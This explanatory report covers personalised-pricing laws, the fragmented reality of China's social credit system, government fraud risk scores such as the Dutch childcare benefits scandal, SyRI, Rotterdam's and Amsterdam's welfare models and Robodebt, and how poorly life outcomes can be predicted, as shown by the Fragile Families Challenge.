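| Place | Main rule | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Sellers must tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price | In force since May 2022 |
| New York State | Sellers must disclose that an algorithm used the customer's data to set a price | In force since November 2025 |
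| Maryland | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge an individual more for untaxed food | In force since October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services may not set personal prices, with exceptions | Starts in July 2027 |
| New Jersey | No one may use personal data to vary the price of groceries and household goods, with exceptions | Starts in August 2027 |
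| Seattle | Ban on surveillance pricing | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Ban, with exceptions for genuine discounts and loyalty schemes | Council passed it on 12 November 2026 |

The July date for Connecticut comes from Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, which accounts for amendments. Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) gives February 2027. Of the three new state laws, only New Jersey's will let shoppers sue, and they could claim triple damages. In Maryland, only the attorney general's office can enforce the law, and it must first give the company 45 days to correct the violation.

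New York's required notice tells shoppers that an algorithm used their data, but not whether other people pay less. Connecticut's notice, for online sellers outside the retail ban, will read "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

New York's legislature also passed a statewide ban in June 2026, which Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed as of 19 November. The Business Council of New York State is campaigning against the ban, arguing that it would stop companies from offering some discounts based on personal data (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). The state's attorney general, Letitia James, whose office helped write the bill, disputes this.

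Discounts are hard to regulate because a shop can present any personal price increase as a discount for everyone else. Instead of charging some people $5 for cereal that costs others $4, it can set the normal price at $5 and send a $1 voucher to the shoppers it expects to go elsewhere. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that Maryland's law does not define a baseline price, so a shop there could do this. The law also covers only prices set for a single consumer, so shops can still charge a whole segment of customers more.

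## Does China give every citizen a social credit score?

No, China has no national score that sums up each citizen's trustworthiness, and no national rule in force at the start of December 2026 creates one. The social credit system, as outsiders call it, is a collection of separate schemes. *China's social credit score*, an explainer from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes the system as highly fragmented, barely digital and focused mainly on businesses. But courts can put individuals on blacklists, and some cities give residents points.

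Suppose Chen, who runs a noodle shop, stops repaying a loan. Her bank reports this to the central bank's credit records, then sues her and wins. She still doesn't pay, so a court bars her from flying. If the court finds that she is hiding money, it also puts her on a public blacklist. Meanwhile, a regulator gives her shop a poor rating for its dirty kitchen, and her city deducts a few points from her local score for a traffic offence. No authority combines all these records into a single score for Chen.

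### Debts and court orders

The central bank, the People's Bank of China, runs a credit bureau with records on more than 1.1 billion people. Lenders report loans and missed payments to the bureau, which deletes a default five years after the borrower settles it. The bureau also offers lenders a number from 0 to 1,000 that predicts default. This number is the closest thing China has to a national score for individuals, but it is a credit score like SCHUFA's and uses only loan data.

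The Supreme People's Court launched the blacklist in 2013 and uses it to publish the names and partly hidden identity numbers of people who refuse to obey judgments (Cao, 2026, *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*). People on the list can't buy tickets for flights or high-speed trains. The court's rules also bar them from staying in luxury hotels, taking holidays, buying property and sending their children to expensive private schools. According to the government, the restrictions had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets by the end of 2018, though one person may have made many attempts.

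Courts can impose these spending limits on anyone who has not obeyed a judgment in time, including people who have no money, but they are supposed to blacklist only those who could pay or who dodge enforcement. The most recent totals come from *867.7万中国人背后的真实处境 到底有多严重？* (七言十语, 2026), a pseudonymous commentary reposted on an overseas site hostile to the Chinese government. It lists 8.677 million people on the blacklist at the end of July 2026 and about 40 million under spending limits, with some people in both groups. The blacklist figure, less than 1% of Chinese adults, is plausible because the *Financial Times* reported 8.54 million in December 2023 using court data.

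A court official told reporters that the number of people on the blacklist fell in 2024 and again in 2025, and called this a positive signal. According to the commentary, the number has since risen for eight months in a row. Neither trend is a good measure of honesty, because the total also depends on how readily courts list people and how many debtors go broke.

People can get around the restrictions. Cao describes a debtor called Gu, who still bought plane and train tickets, made 25 trips abroad and moved money through his parents-in-law's bank cards. A court eventually convicted him. In 2025, Chinese courts held 4,461 people criminally responsible for defying judgments.

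### Ratings for companies

Regulators mostly rate companies. Tax offices, for example, grade them from A to D, and a low grade brings more inspections and can make it harder to borrow. Serious offenders go on a blacklist for their sector.

The authorities removed 12,028 entries from the tax blacklist in the first nine months of 2026, according to *今年已有1219户重大税收违法失信主体修复信用* (Liu, 2026). Only 1,219 of these came off early because the offenders paid what they owed, a total of 1.355 billion yuan, or an average of about 1.1 million yuan ($160,000). Most of the others probably came off because the usual three-year publication period had ended.

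Even companies have no single score yet. In spring 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to develop a common rating of companies' credit status, so the law firm CMS expects companies to get a single score. If China builds a universal social credit score, companies will probably get it first.

### City points and Sesame Credit

The most famous city scheme is in Rongcheng, a coastal city of about 700,000 people in Shandong province. Residents started with 1,000 points. The journalist Simina Mistreanu reported in *Foreign Policy* in 2018 that a traffic ticket cost five points and a city-level award, such as one for heroism, earned 30. Some lesser awards earned five. A score of 1,050 was enough for the top class, and anyone below 600 was in the lowest. The rewards included a winter heating discount of about $50, bicycle hire without a deposit and better loan terms.

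In 2019, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that coordinates social credit, said that cities could use points to reward people but not to punish them. Rongcheng has since made its scheme voluntary.

Rewards alone can be unfair. Liu and Rona-Tas (2024) studied the rules of a scheme that the government treats as a national model. According to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, titled *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, city residents and government employees had more chances to earn rewards, while people in the countryside faced more penalties. The state also watched government employees more closely than ordinary citizens, so it was using points to discipline its own staff too.

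Sesame Credit is a private score from Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. It launched in January 2015 and runs from 350 to 950. Users opt in, and Ant calculates the score from information such as payments, purchases and, at least originally, social contacts. A high score lets people hire a bicycle or book a hotel without a deposit, so Sesame is a commercial reputation score with some features of a credit score. From 2015, people on the court blacklist lost Sesame points, which was an important link to the state. But in 2017 the central bank declined to license Sesame and seven other companies as credit bureaus, partly because of conflicts of interest.

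### From the 2014 outline to the rules of 2026

MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* traces the system to attempts in the early 1990s to help banks lend to people and small firms without financial records. From 2011, officials treated it as a way to solve all kinds of social problems. The State Council's 2014 planning outline called for a system by 2020 that would make government, business, society and the courts more trustworthy, but it did not propose a single score for citizens.

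A 2016 policy document added the principle that people who break trust in one place should face restrictions everywhere. Dozens of agencies then agreed to punish each other's offenders. Local governments created their own lists and penalties, and in 2020 the State Council told them that every punishment needed a legal basis.

A national law could have settled the question, and the NDRC published a draft in November 2022. As of January 2026, NPC Observer's page tracking the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, listed it as not yet enacted. The National People's Congress Standing Committee (2026) does not include the bill in its legislative plan for the year, even among those that need more research.

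In March 2025, the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council jointly issued guidelines that call for a social credit system covering every type of person and organisation under uniform rules. The Yuzhong district planning office's *关于转发《中共中央办公厅、国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见》的通知* (2026) reproduces them. The guidelines begin with the government itself. An authority that breaks its contracts should have the breach put on its record and lose access to some public funds.

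The NDRC later set more specific limits through a list of permitted punishments. Public bodies may not impose others unless a law, regulation or central policy document allows it. The list's explanatory note, *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025 年版）》的说明* (2025), sorts the 14 measures into three kinds. The first takes away rights, for instance by restricting spending, travel abroad, jobs or schooling. The second denies people public grants, honours or simpler procedures, or subjects them to closer inspection. The third covers actions by private organisations, such as adding information to a commercial credit report. The 2026 edition also has 14 measures and is valid for two years, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026).

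Since 1 April 2026, people and companies have also had a right to "credit repair". Under the NDRC's *信用修复管理办法* (credit repair measures), those who have corrected an offence can apply to have the record taken down. The authorities must then stop sharing and using it and lift the related punishments. The right does not cover offences that laws or central policy declare beyond repair.

These documents differ a good deal in legal force:

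| Document | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme People's Court rules on the blacklist and spending limits | Blacklist since 2013 | Binding on courts and debtors |
| Planning outline | 2014 | Policy for officials, for the years to 2020 |
| Draft national law | 2022 | None |
| Central guidelines | March 2025 | Policy that officials must follow, but not a law |
| List of permitted punishments | 2026 edition | Limits public bodies, subject to laws and central policy |
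| Credit repair measures | In force since April 2026 | Binding ministry rules |

Cities and provinces can pass their own binding social credit regulations, and some still do. In July 2026, Liaoning province approved the *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026), a regulation for the city of Chaoyang. It covers individuals and companies, and defines social credit as how well they obey the law and keep their agreements. Because there is no national law, residents of different cities can live under different rules.

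The government is also adding rewards. In November 2026 the NDRC and the central bank published a list of more than 200, according to Wei's *事关守信激励措施 两部门作出部署* (2026). Individuals and organisations that an authority has recognised as trustworthy can get faster paperwork, fewer inspections or perks from airlines, banks and online platforms. According to *以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (2026), an editorial in the business newspaper Yicai, 25 categories of people and organisations qualify. Some rewards are extra points or a better grade in a public credit rating, so scores remain part of the system.

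### What Chinese people think of it

Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018 and found that 80% approved of social credit systems and 1% disapproved. Approval was highest among older, richer, better-educated and urban people. But many respondents may have been thinking of Sesame Credit, since most used a commercial scheme and only about 7% said they were part of a local government one.

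Some may also have been afraid to criticise a government policy. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) measured this fear in China with a list experiment. They gave some respondents a list of harmless statements and others the same list plus a sensitive one, and asked only how many statements each person agreed with. The difference between the groups' averages shows what share of people agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it. Direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. Nobody has measured the effect of fear on Kostka's figure, but if it inflated the figure by as much, approval would still be about 55%.

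Support also depends on what people know about the system. In an experiment, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) found that support fell when they told Chinese students that the state could use social credit for repression. Telling students that it helped to keep order did not raise support. The 80% support in Kostka's survey may therefore partly reflect how little respondents had heard about the system's risks.

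Engelmann and colleagues (2019) analysed 194,829 records from Beijing's social credit website and 942 reports from the national site, Credit China. Most blacklist entries explained in detail what the person or company had done and how this had led to the punishment. The "redlists" of model citizens and companies were much vaguer about what had earned the praise. This suggests that people can usually find out what conduct leads to blacklisting, but the published entries don't reveal how often they are wrong.

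Later interviews suggest that city schemes play little part in most residents' lives. Li and Kostka (2022) found that people accepted their local scheme but rarely engaged with it. Interviews can't provide a national participation rate, but this finding fits the 7% in Kostka's survey.

### Enforcement or extra punishment?

Defenders see social credit mainly as a way to enforce existing orders from courts and regulators. A court award of 100,000 yuan is worth little to someone who can't collect it. The Supreme People's Court (2026) reports that Chinese courts received 6.18 million enforcement cases in the first half of the year, 10% more than a year earlier. They fully enforced about 41% of cases and recovered about 51% of the money. Other countries also put pressure on debtors. Germany has public debtor directories, and American states can suspend the driving licences of parents who don't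 pay child support.

The court's figures show that enforcement is a problem, but they don't show that the blacklist helps. A travel ban can't make debtors pay if they have no money. Courts also freeze bank accounts and seize property, and nobody knows what the recovery rate would be without the list.

Critics object that the punishments go far beyond the original offence. A debtor's child can lose a place at a private school, and employers and neighbours can look up the debtor's name online. Due process can also be poor. Human Rights Watch described the case of Li Xiaolin, a lawyer who learned he was on the court blacklist when he tried to buy a plane ticket in 2016. A court had ordered him to apologise in a defamation case, then judged his apology insincere.

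Both sides have a point, because some punishments are easier to justify than others. Barring debtors from luxury hotels stops them from spending money they owe to someone else, but it is harder to justify shutting them out of a job or school. The rules of 2025 and 2026 make it harder for local officials to invent punishments, and credit repair gives people a way off many lists. But the permitted measures still include restrictions on jobs and schooling, and central policy documents can add more without a vote in the legislature.

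### How the universal score became famous

In its 2014 planning outline, the Chinese government promised a social credit system by 2020. Seven months later, Sesame Credit began showing users a three-digit score, and Western writers treated the two as one system. In October 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, warned Americans about China's "nightmarish citizen scores". Many reports later presented Rongcheng, where the local government did give residents points, as a preview of what would happen across the country.

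Politicians and researchers repeated the idea. In 2018 the US vice president, Mike Pence, said that China planned to have an "Orwellian" system based on a social credit score by 2020. Even the paper by Engelmann and colleagues opens by saying that China's system is expected to become a nationwide scoring system. The idea also influenced the EU's ban on social scoring.

*Китай, де за вами стежать навіть сміттєві баки* (Nesterenko, 2026), published by a Ukrainian television channel in September 2026, still claims that China rates every citizen around the clock. It says that people lose points for jaywalking, playing video games for too long or posting careless comments, and that those with low ratings can't buy tickets for flights or fast trains. The claim about video games probably comes from a 2015 interview in which a Sesame Credit manager said that someone who played for ten hours a day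 would count as idle. The ticket ban is real, but it applies to people who disobey a court, whatever their score in a city scheme or an app.

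## How do governments score people for fraud and other risks?

Outside China, governments mostly score people for one purpose at a time. A welfare office may rank claimants by the chance that it is overpaying them, an employment service may estimate how soon someone will find work, and border police may look for risky passengers before a plane lands. Such a score usually determines whom officials look at more closely. That scrutiny can lead to a request for bank statements, a home visit or a stopped payment.

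### From old investigations to a list of suspects

To build a fraud score, a welfare office starts with people it has already investigated. It records what it knew about each of them beforehand, such as their age, household and earlier claims, and what the investigators found. A model learns which attributes were more common among those found to have committed fraud, and then scores every current claimant. The office sends the highest-scoring claimants to its investigators, and often sets the cut-off by how many cases they have time for.

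A welfare office learns about fraud only among the claimants it investigates, whereas a lender eventually learns which of its borrowers default. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, and 2% of the claimants in each district cheat. Investigators check 500 people in the first district and find 10 cheats, then check 100 in the second and find 2. If a model trained on these results treats everyone who wasn't checked as honest, the first district will appear five times as risky as the second.

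Leaving out the people nobody checked removes this error but can introduce another. Suppose investigators check 100 men at random and 100 women because of anonymous tips, and find 2 cheats among the men and 20 among the women. The model will learn that women are ten times as risky, even if men and women cheat equally often. The labels can be wrong too, for instance if investigators treat an honest mistake on a form as fraud. Fraud scores can also create the kind of feedback loop that the developers of Durham's HART model warned about.

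### Looking for 200 cheats among 10,000 claimants

Suppose 2% of 10,000 claimants cheat, so there are 200 cheats and 9,800 honest people. If a model flags 60% of the cheats and 10% of the honest claimants, investigators will check 120 cheats and 980 honest people. About 89% of the people they investigate will have done nothing wrong, because honest claimants outnumber cheats 49 to 1.

The table compares this model with random checks and with a weaker model that finds 50% more cheats than random checks do.

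| Method | People investigated | Cheats found | Innocent people investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 1,100 | 120 | 980 |
| Weak model | 1,100 | 33 | 1,067 |
| Random checks | 1,100 | 22 | 1,078 |
| Random checks until they find 120 cheats | 6,000 | 120 | 5,880 |

If an investigation costs €400 and each cheat it finds saves €5,000, the good model saves the office €160,000. The weak model loses €275,000, although it is better than chance. Neither figure includes the harm to innocent claimants who are investigated. They may lose only an afternoon looking for documents, but in the Netherlands some families lost their savings.

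### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those with low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, began using a model to pick out applications likely to be wrong. The model was trained on correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality, according to the IAPP.

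Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the Dutch tax authority immediately suspended payments to families its risk-scoring system selected. A civil servant then reviewed the application but could not see what had caused the high score. Officials asked parents for more evidence and often refused to tell them what was missing.

The tax authority could reclaim a family's entire childcare benefit over a missing signature or an incomplete payment of the parents' own share. For example, a mother with childcare costs of €10,000 might receive €9,600 and have to pay the other €400 herself. If she paid only €300, she could have to return the whole €9,600. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new methods, which gave it a reason to treat mistakes as fraud.

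Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The data protection authority had already found the tax authority's use of dual nationality unlawful and discriminatory. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax authority still had the second nationality of more than 1.4 million people on file in May 2018. The tax authority said it had stopped using this information in the model in October 2018, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

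Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The repayment rules and the officials' silence would have ruined families no matter how the tax authority selected them. The model helped select the families, using their nationality.

### The tax authority's blacklist

The tax authority also kept a list of people it suspected of fraud, called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, "fraud signalling facility"). The list included 270,000 people, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). According to DutchNews.nl (2022), some were parents caught up in the childcare scandal, but the list also covered other taxes and benefits.

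A press report in the AI Incident Database says being on the list raised a person's risk score for childcare benefits. It also says an audit found that officials had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance". An official's prejudice could therefore raise a person's risk score.

In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax authority a record €3.7 million for violations involving its fraud blacklist between November 2013 and February 2020. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), published by the EU's board of data protection regulators, breaks down the fine. The largest part, €1 million, was for having no legal basis for the list. The tax authority had also failed to define the list's purpose, kept wrong and outdated entries, stored them for too long and protected them badly. It had waited more than a year to ask its own privacy supervisor for advice.

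A fine on a tax authority mostly moves money within the state. Compensation matters more to the people on the list. The Council of State, the Netherlands' highest administrative court, has ruled that they can go to court if the finance ministry refuses to compensate them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* summarises the case.

### Why a court stopped SyRI

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") linked records from municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies to find fraud. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers challenged the law that authorized it. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes as much of the system as the state was willing to explain.

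The model gave people points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones. Anyone whose total passed a cut-off became a "potential hit". The government gave the example of a person with several lock-up garages who registered multiple vehicles within a short time. Analysts checked the hits for errors and sent risk reports to the agencies, which could use them for two years. Nobody told the people concerned unless they asked.

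The court accepted much of the state's case. The claimants did not dispute the state's figures, which included €153 million in social security fraud, and the court agreed that the need to act was pressing. It also held that the state did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI worked.

The European Convention on Human Rights requires a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting people's private lives. The SyRI law did not reveal which facts counted as signs of fraud, how the model worked or how officials had validated it. People therefore could not defend themselves against a risk report, and the court could not check whether the model put poor people or immigrants at a disadvantage. The court took this risk seriously because SyRI could process large amounts of data and used risk profiles. It held that using SyRI only in "problem districts", as the government had done, was not necessarily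 disproportionate. The court declared that the law had no binding effect.

The court objected to SyRI's secret scoring because it lacked enough safeguards to make up for the secrecy, so the ruling does not rule out scores that outsiders can check. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

### Rotterdam's list of welfare recipients

The most thorough outside examination of a welfare score is *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (2023), by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues at the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. They analyzed a model that Rotterdam had used from 2017 to 2021. The city gave them the model, its code and, accidentally, training data.

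The model ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients using 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated the highest-ranked people, about 1,000 a year on average. To test the effect of language skills, the journalists made two copies of the training data that were identical except that everyone spoke poor Dutch in the first and good Dutch in the second. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people in the first copy. When they compared a typical migrant mother with a single Dutch man in the same way, the mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged.

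The journalists did not know who had actually broken the rules, so they couldn't test whether the high-scoring groups broke them more often. But the training data was unrepresentative. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have had about 880, and age affected the scores more than any other attribute.

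Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than random selection. If random checks find a problem in 21% of cases, checks chosen by the model would find a problem in about 32%, and the other 68% would find none. These problems include both deliberate fraud and unreported changes in people's living situation or finances.

Rotterdam accepted that the model was biased. The city had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. By then, government-backed auditors had found that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a later story published by the Pulitzer Center.

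### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it developed its own model, Smart Check, between 2019 and 2023. More than half of its investigations into welfare applications found nothing wrong, and the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check used 15 attributes, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model that people can interpret. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, who wanted the city to stop the project. They argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

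Amsterdam wanted its welfare fraud algorithm to wrongly flag the same share of people in every group. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model in the first tests was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few authorities do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

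To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to cases that had deserved an investigation and more weight to cases that had not. They did the opposite for Western applicants. Most of the gap disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved an investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners.

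The model probably flagged too many people because its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. More than half of its training cases had deserved an investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have fixed that. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. The published accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so the comparison between the model and the caseworkers is less certain.

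In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot, which had cost an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, objects that the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who have biases of their own. He is right that stopping the model did nothing about those biases, but keeping a model that led to more investigations and found few extra errors would not have addressed them either.

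### Sweden, France and Austria

Sweden's social insurance agency used a similar model to select parents for investigation when they claimed benefits for looking after sick children. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* found that it wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes more often than others. They had data on people the agency selected at random as well as by score, which the Rotterdam investigation lacked. The data protection regulator opened an inquiry in 2025 and closed it that November because the agency had stopped using the model.

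France's family benefits agency uses a model to score households. It confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. Campaigners have taken the agency to court, arguing that the model discriminates against disabled people and people on low incomes.

Austria's employment service designed a score to sort jobseekers by their chance of finding work. It planned to spend most on those in the middle, who it thought would benefit most from training. In a version published in 2018, being a woman lowered the predicted odds of finding work by about 13%. Caring for a relative lowered them by about another 14%, but only for women. The developers defended this as an accurate picture of the labour market. Accuracy is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but it doesn't justify giving someone less help because employers discriminate against people like her.

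The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in 2020, but a court overturned the ban. In December 2023 the country's highest administrative court sent the case back because the lower court had not properly examined how far counsellors would rely on the score.

### Robodebt made a different mistake

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which often appears in lists of failed algorithms, used a simple rule rather than a prediction. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used this rule to calculate how much people on benefits supposedly owed it. The rule took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight.

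Suppose Mia earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the rule assumed that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. The government then told her to repay benefits she had been entitled to, unless she could find old payslips showing what she had actually earned each fortnight.

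The scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone, and it later agreed to refund or cancel the debts. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

Even a good risk score will flag some innocent people, so an authority has to investigate before it acts. Robodebt skipped that step and treated estimates of people's income as proof of debt. Better training data or a different cut-off could not have fixed that. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant also uses automatic eligibility checks. The High Court ruled the grant's vetting system unconstitutional, and the government's appeal was pending in August 2026, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to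 decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

### Travellers and visa applicants

Border agencies publish much less about how they assess people than welfare offices do. US Customs and Border Protection's Automated Targeting System compares passengers' details with watchlists and with patterns that officials associate with crime or terrorism. Its privacy assessments describe the sources of data and state that the system gives numerical scores to cargo but not to travellers. The agency keeps the patterns and error rates secret. Travellers can request some of their records but not the agency's assessment of their risk.

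Another American programme, Quiet Skies, used secret rules to select airline passengers for extra screening, and air marshals watched some of them during flights. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the programme had no adequate measures of whether it worked. The department ended it in 2025, saying that it had cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped any terrorist attacks.

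EU countries also check airline passengers against databases and risk criteria. In a 2022 ruling, the EU Court of Justice noted that officials who reviewed the automatic matches had dismissed at least five out of six in 2018 and 2019. The court required such reviews and barred self-learning systems from changing the criteria by themselves.

The EU scheduled its ETIAS travel permit, for visitors who don't need a visa, to start in the last quarter of 2026. Its rules allow risk indicators that combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The combinations that count as risky are not public. If an applicant matches one, the application goes to an official, who can't refuse it because of the match alone.

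Some governments have used nationality more directly to assess visa applicants. Britain's Home Office used a tool that rated applicants green, amber or red based partly on their nationality, and dropped it in 2020 after campaigners sued. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) mentions that Dutch authorities also profiled visa applicants by nationality and ethnicity.

### Are random checks better?

Authorities argue that they can't investigate everyone and that random checks waste time because almost everyone checked is honest. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited the home of every welfare applicant, and a good score would spare most applicants that visit. Rotterdam adds that finding errors early also helps claimants, because they have less to repay.

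The few published comparisons give this argument some support. Rotterdam's model was 50% better than random selection. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions reported in 2024 that a model for detecting fraud in benefit advances was about three times as effective as random selection, though an internal analysis also found disparities by age, disability and nationality. To find 210 cases at Rotterdam's rates, the city would have to investigate 790 innocent people with random checks, or about 460 with the model. But the model spares those 330 or so people only if the city carries out fewer investigations. If the city still checks 1,000 people a year, it finds 105 more cases and investigates 685 innocent people, who are more likely to be young, poor or bad at Dutch.

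In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which advises the Dutch government, called for a halt to the use of data-driven profiling to fight fraud and crime until there are proper safeguards (NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026)). Its examples included the agency that pays student grants, which had selected students with a migration background for checks more often than other students.

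Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the commission's inquiry, says in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that random sampling is at least as effective as profiling. The Rotterdam and British figures contradict this if effectiveness means finding more cases per check. His case is stronger on fairness, because random checks spread the burden evenly. They also show how common fraud is, which an authority needs to know to judge whether a score works, but an authority that uses a score could learn this by choosing some of its cases at random. The commission wants the government to prove that profiling is effective and does not discriminate before using it again. In July 2026 the Dutch government told parliament that it would respond later.

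## How accurate are the predictions?

A score can be accurate for a group even when what any one member will do is very uncertain. In Lena's band at the online shop, the predicted default risk of 16% was exactly right. Of the 200 people in the band, 32 defaulted, but the other 168 paid.

If Lena pays for her refrigerator, the model wasn't necessarily wrong about her, because a risk of 16% allows for either outcome. The shop can test the prediction only by checking how many people with similar scores default. Lena's predicted risk also depends on what the shop knows about her. If the shop learned who has savings, it might find that 160 people in her band have a risk of 5% and the other 40 have a risk of 60%. The band would still have 32 defaults, and both sets of predictions would be calibrated, but the shop could now accept 160 people it used to refuse.

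Researchers often measure accuracy with R², which compares a model's errors with the errors from predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

An R² of 0 means the model is no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 means it is always right. The shop's model ranks people fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78, but its R² is only 0.11. Even in the band it rates worst, 70% of people repay.

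### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of how well researchers can predict people's lives. The test was a competition that used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, from the child's birth to age nine. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, tested the children and visited their homes.

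The organisers chose six outcomes from when the child was 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship it faced, such as unpaid bills
- whether the child's main carer had been laid off
- whether the carer had taken part in job training

The organizers gave the competitors these outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for testing. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them using machine learning.

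Salganik and colleagues report that the best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.19, the typical error in predicting a child's grades is only 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for every child.

The organisers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. This model was only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Most teams did badly on the same families, typically those that had experienced something unusual, so combining the entries barely helped.

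The predictions could still be useful despite these results. R² tends to be low for rare events, and only about 6% of the families had been evicted. Domingue, Rahal and colleagues (2025) also point out that R² is hard to compare across events with different base rates, in *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy*. A model with an R² of 0.05 could flag a tenth of the families, of whom 22% were evicted, compared with about 4% of the rest. That would help a charity decide where to offer rent advice, but a landlord who used the model to reject tenants would be wrong about 78% of the families it flagged.

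### Why the outcomes were hard to predict

Sara McLanahan, one of the researchers behind the family study, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. To find out more, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted.

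They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error arises because people with identical data have different outcomes. Learning error arises because the model has not found the true average outcome for those people. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error.

The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. Some events happened after data collection ended. Bella, for example, had a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed and Bella dropped out of school. Charles, who went to school online, spent one term in the basement playing video games. His average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement and his grades recovered.

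Other facts were missing from the survey or recorded too coarsely. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, which no survey question covered. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. That answer did not show that the two physically fought, or that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

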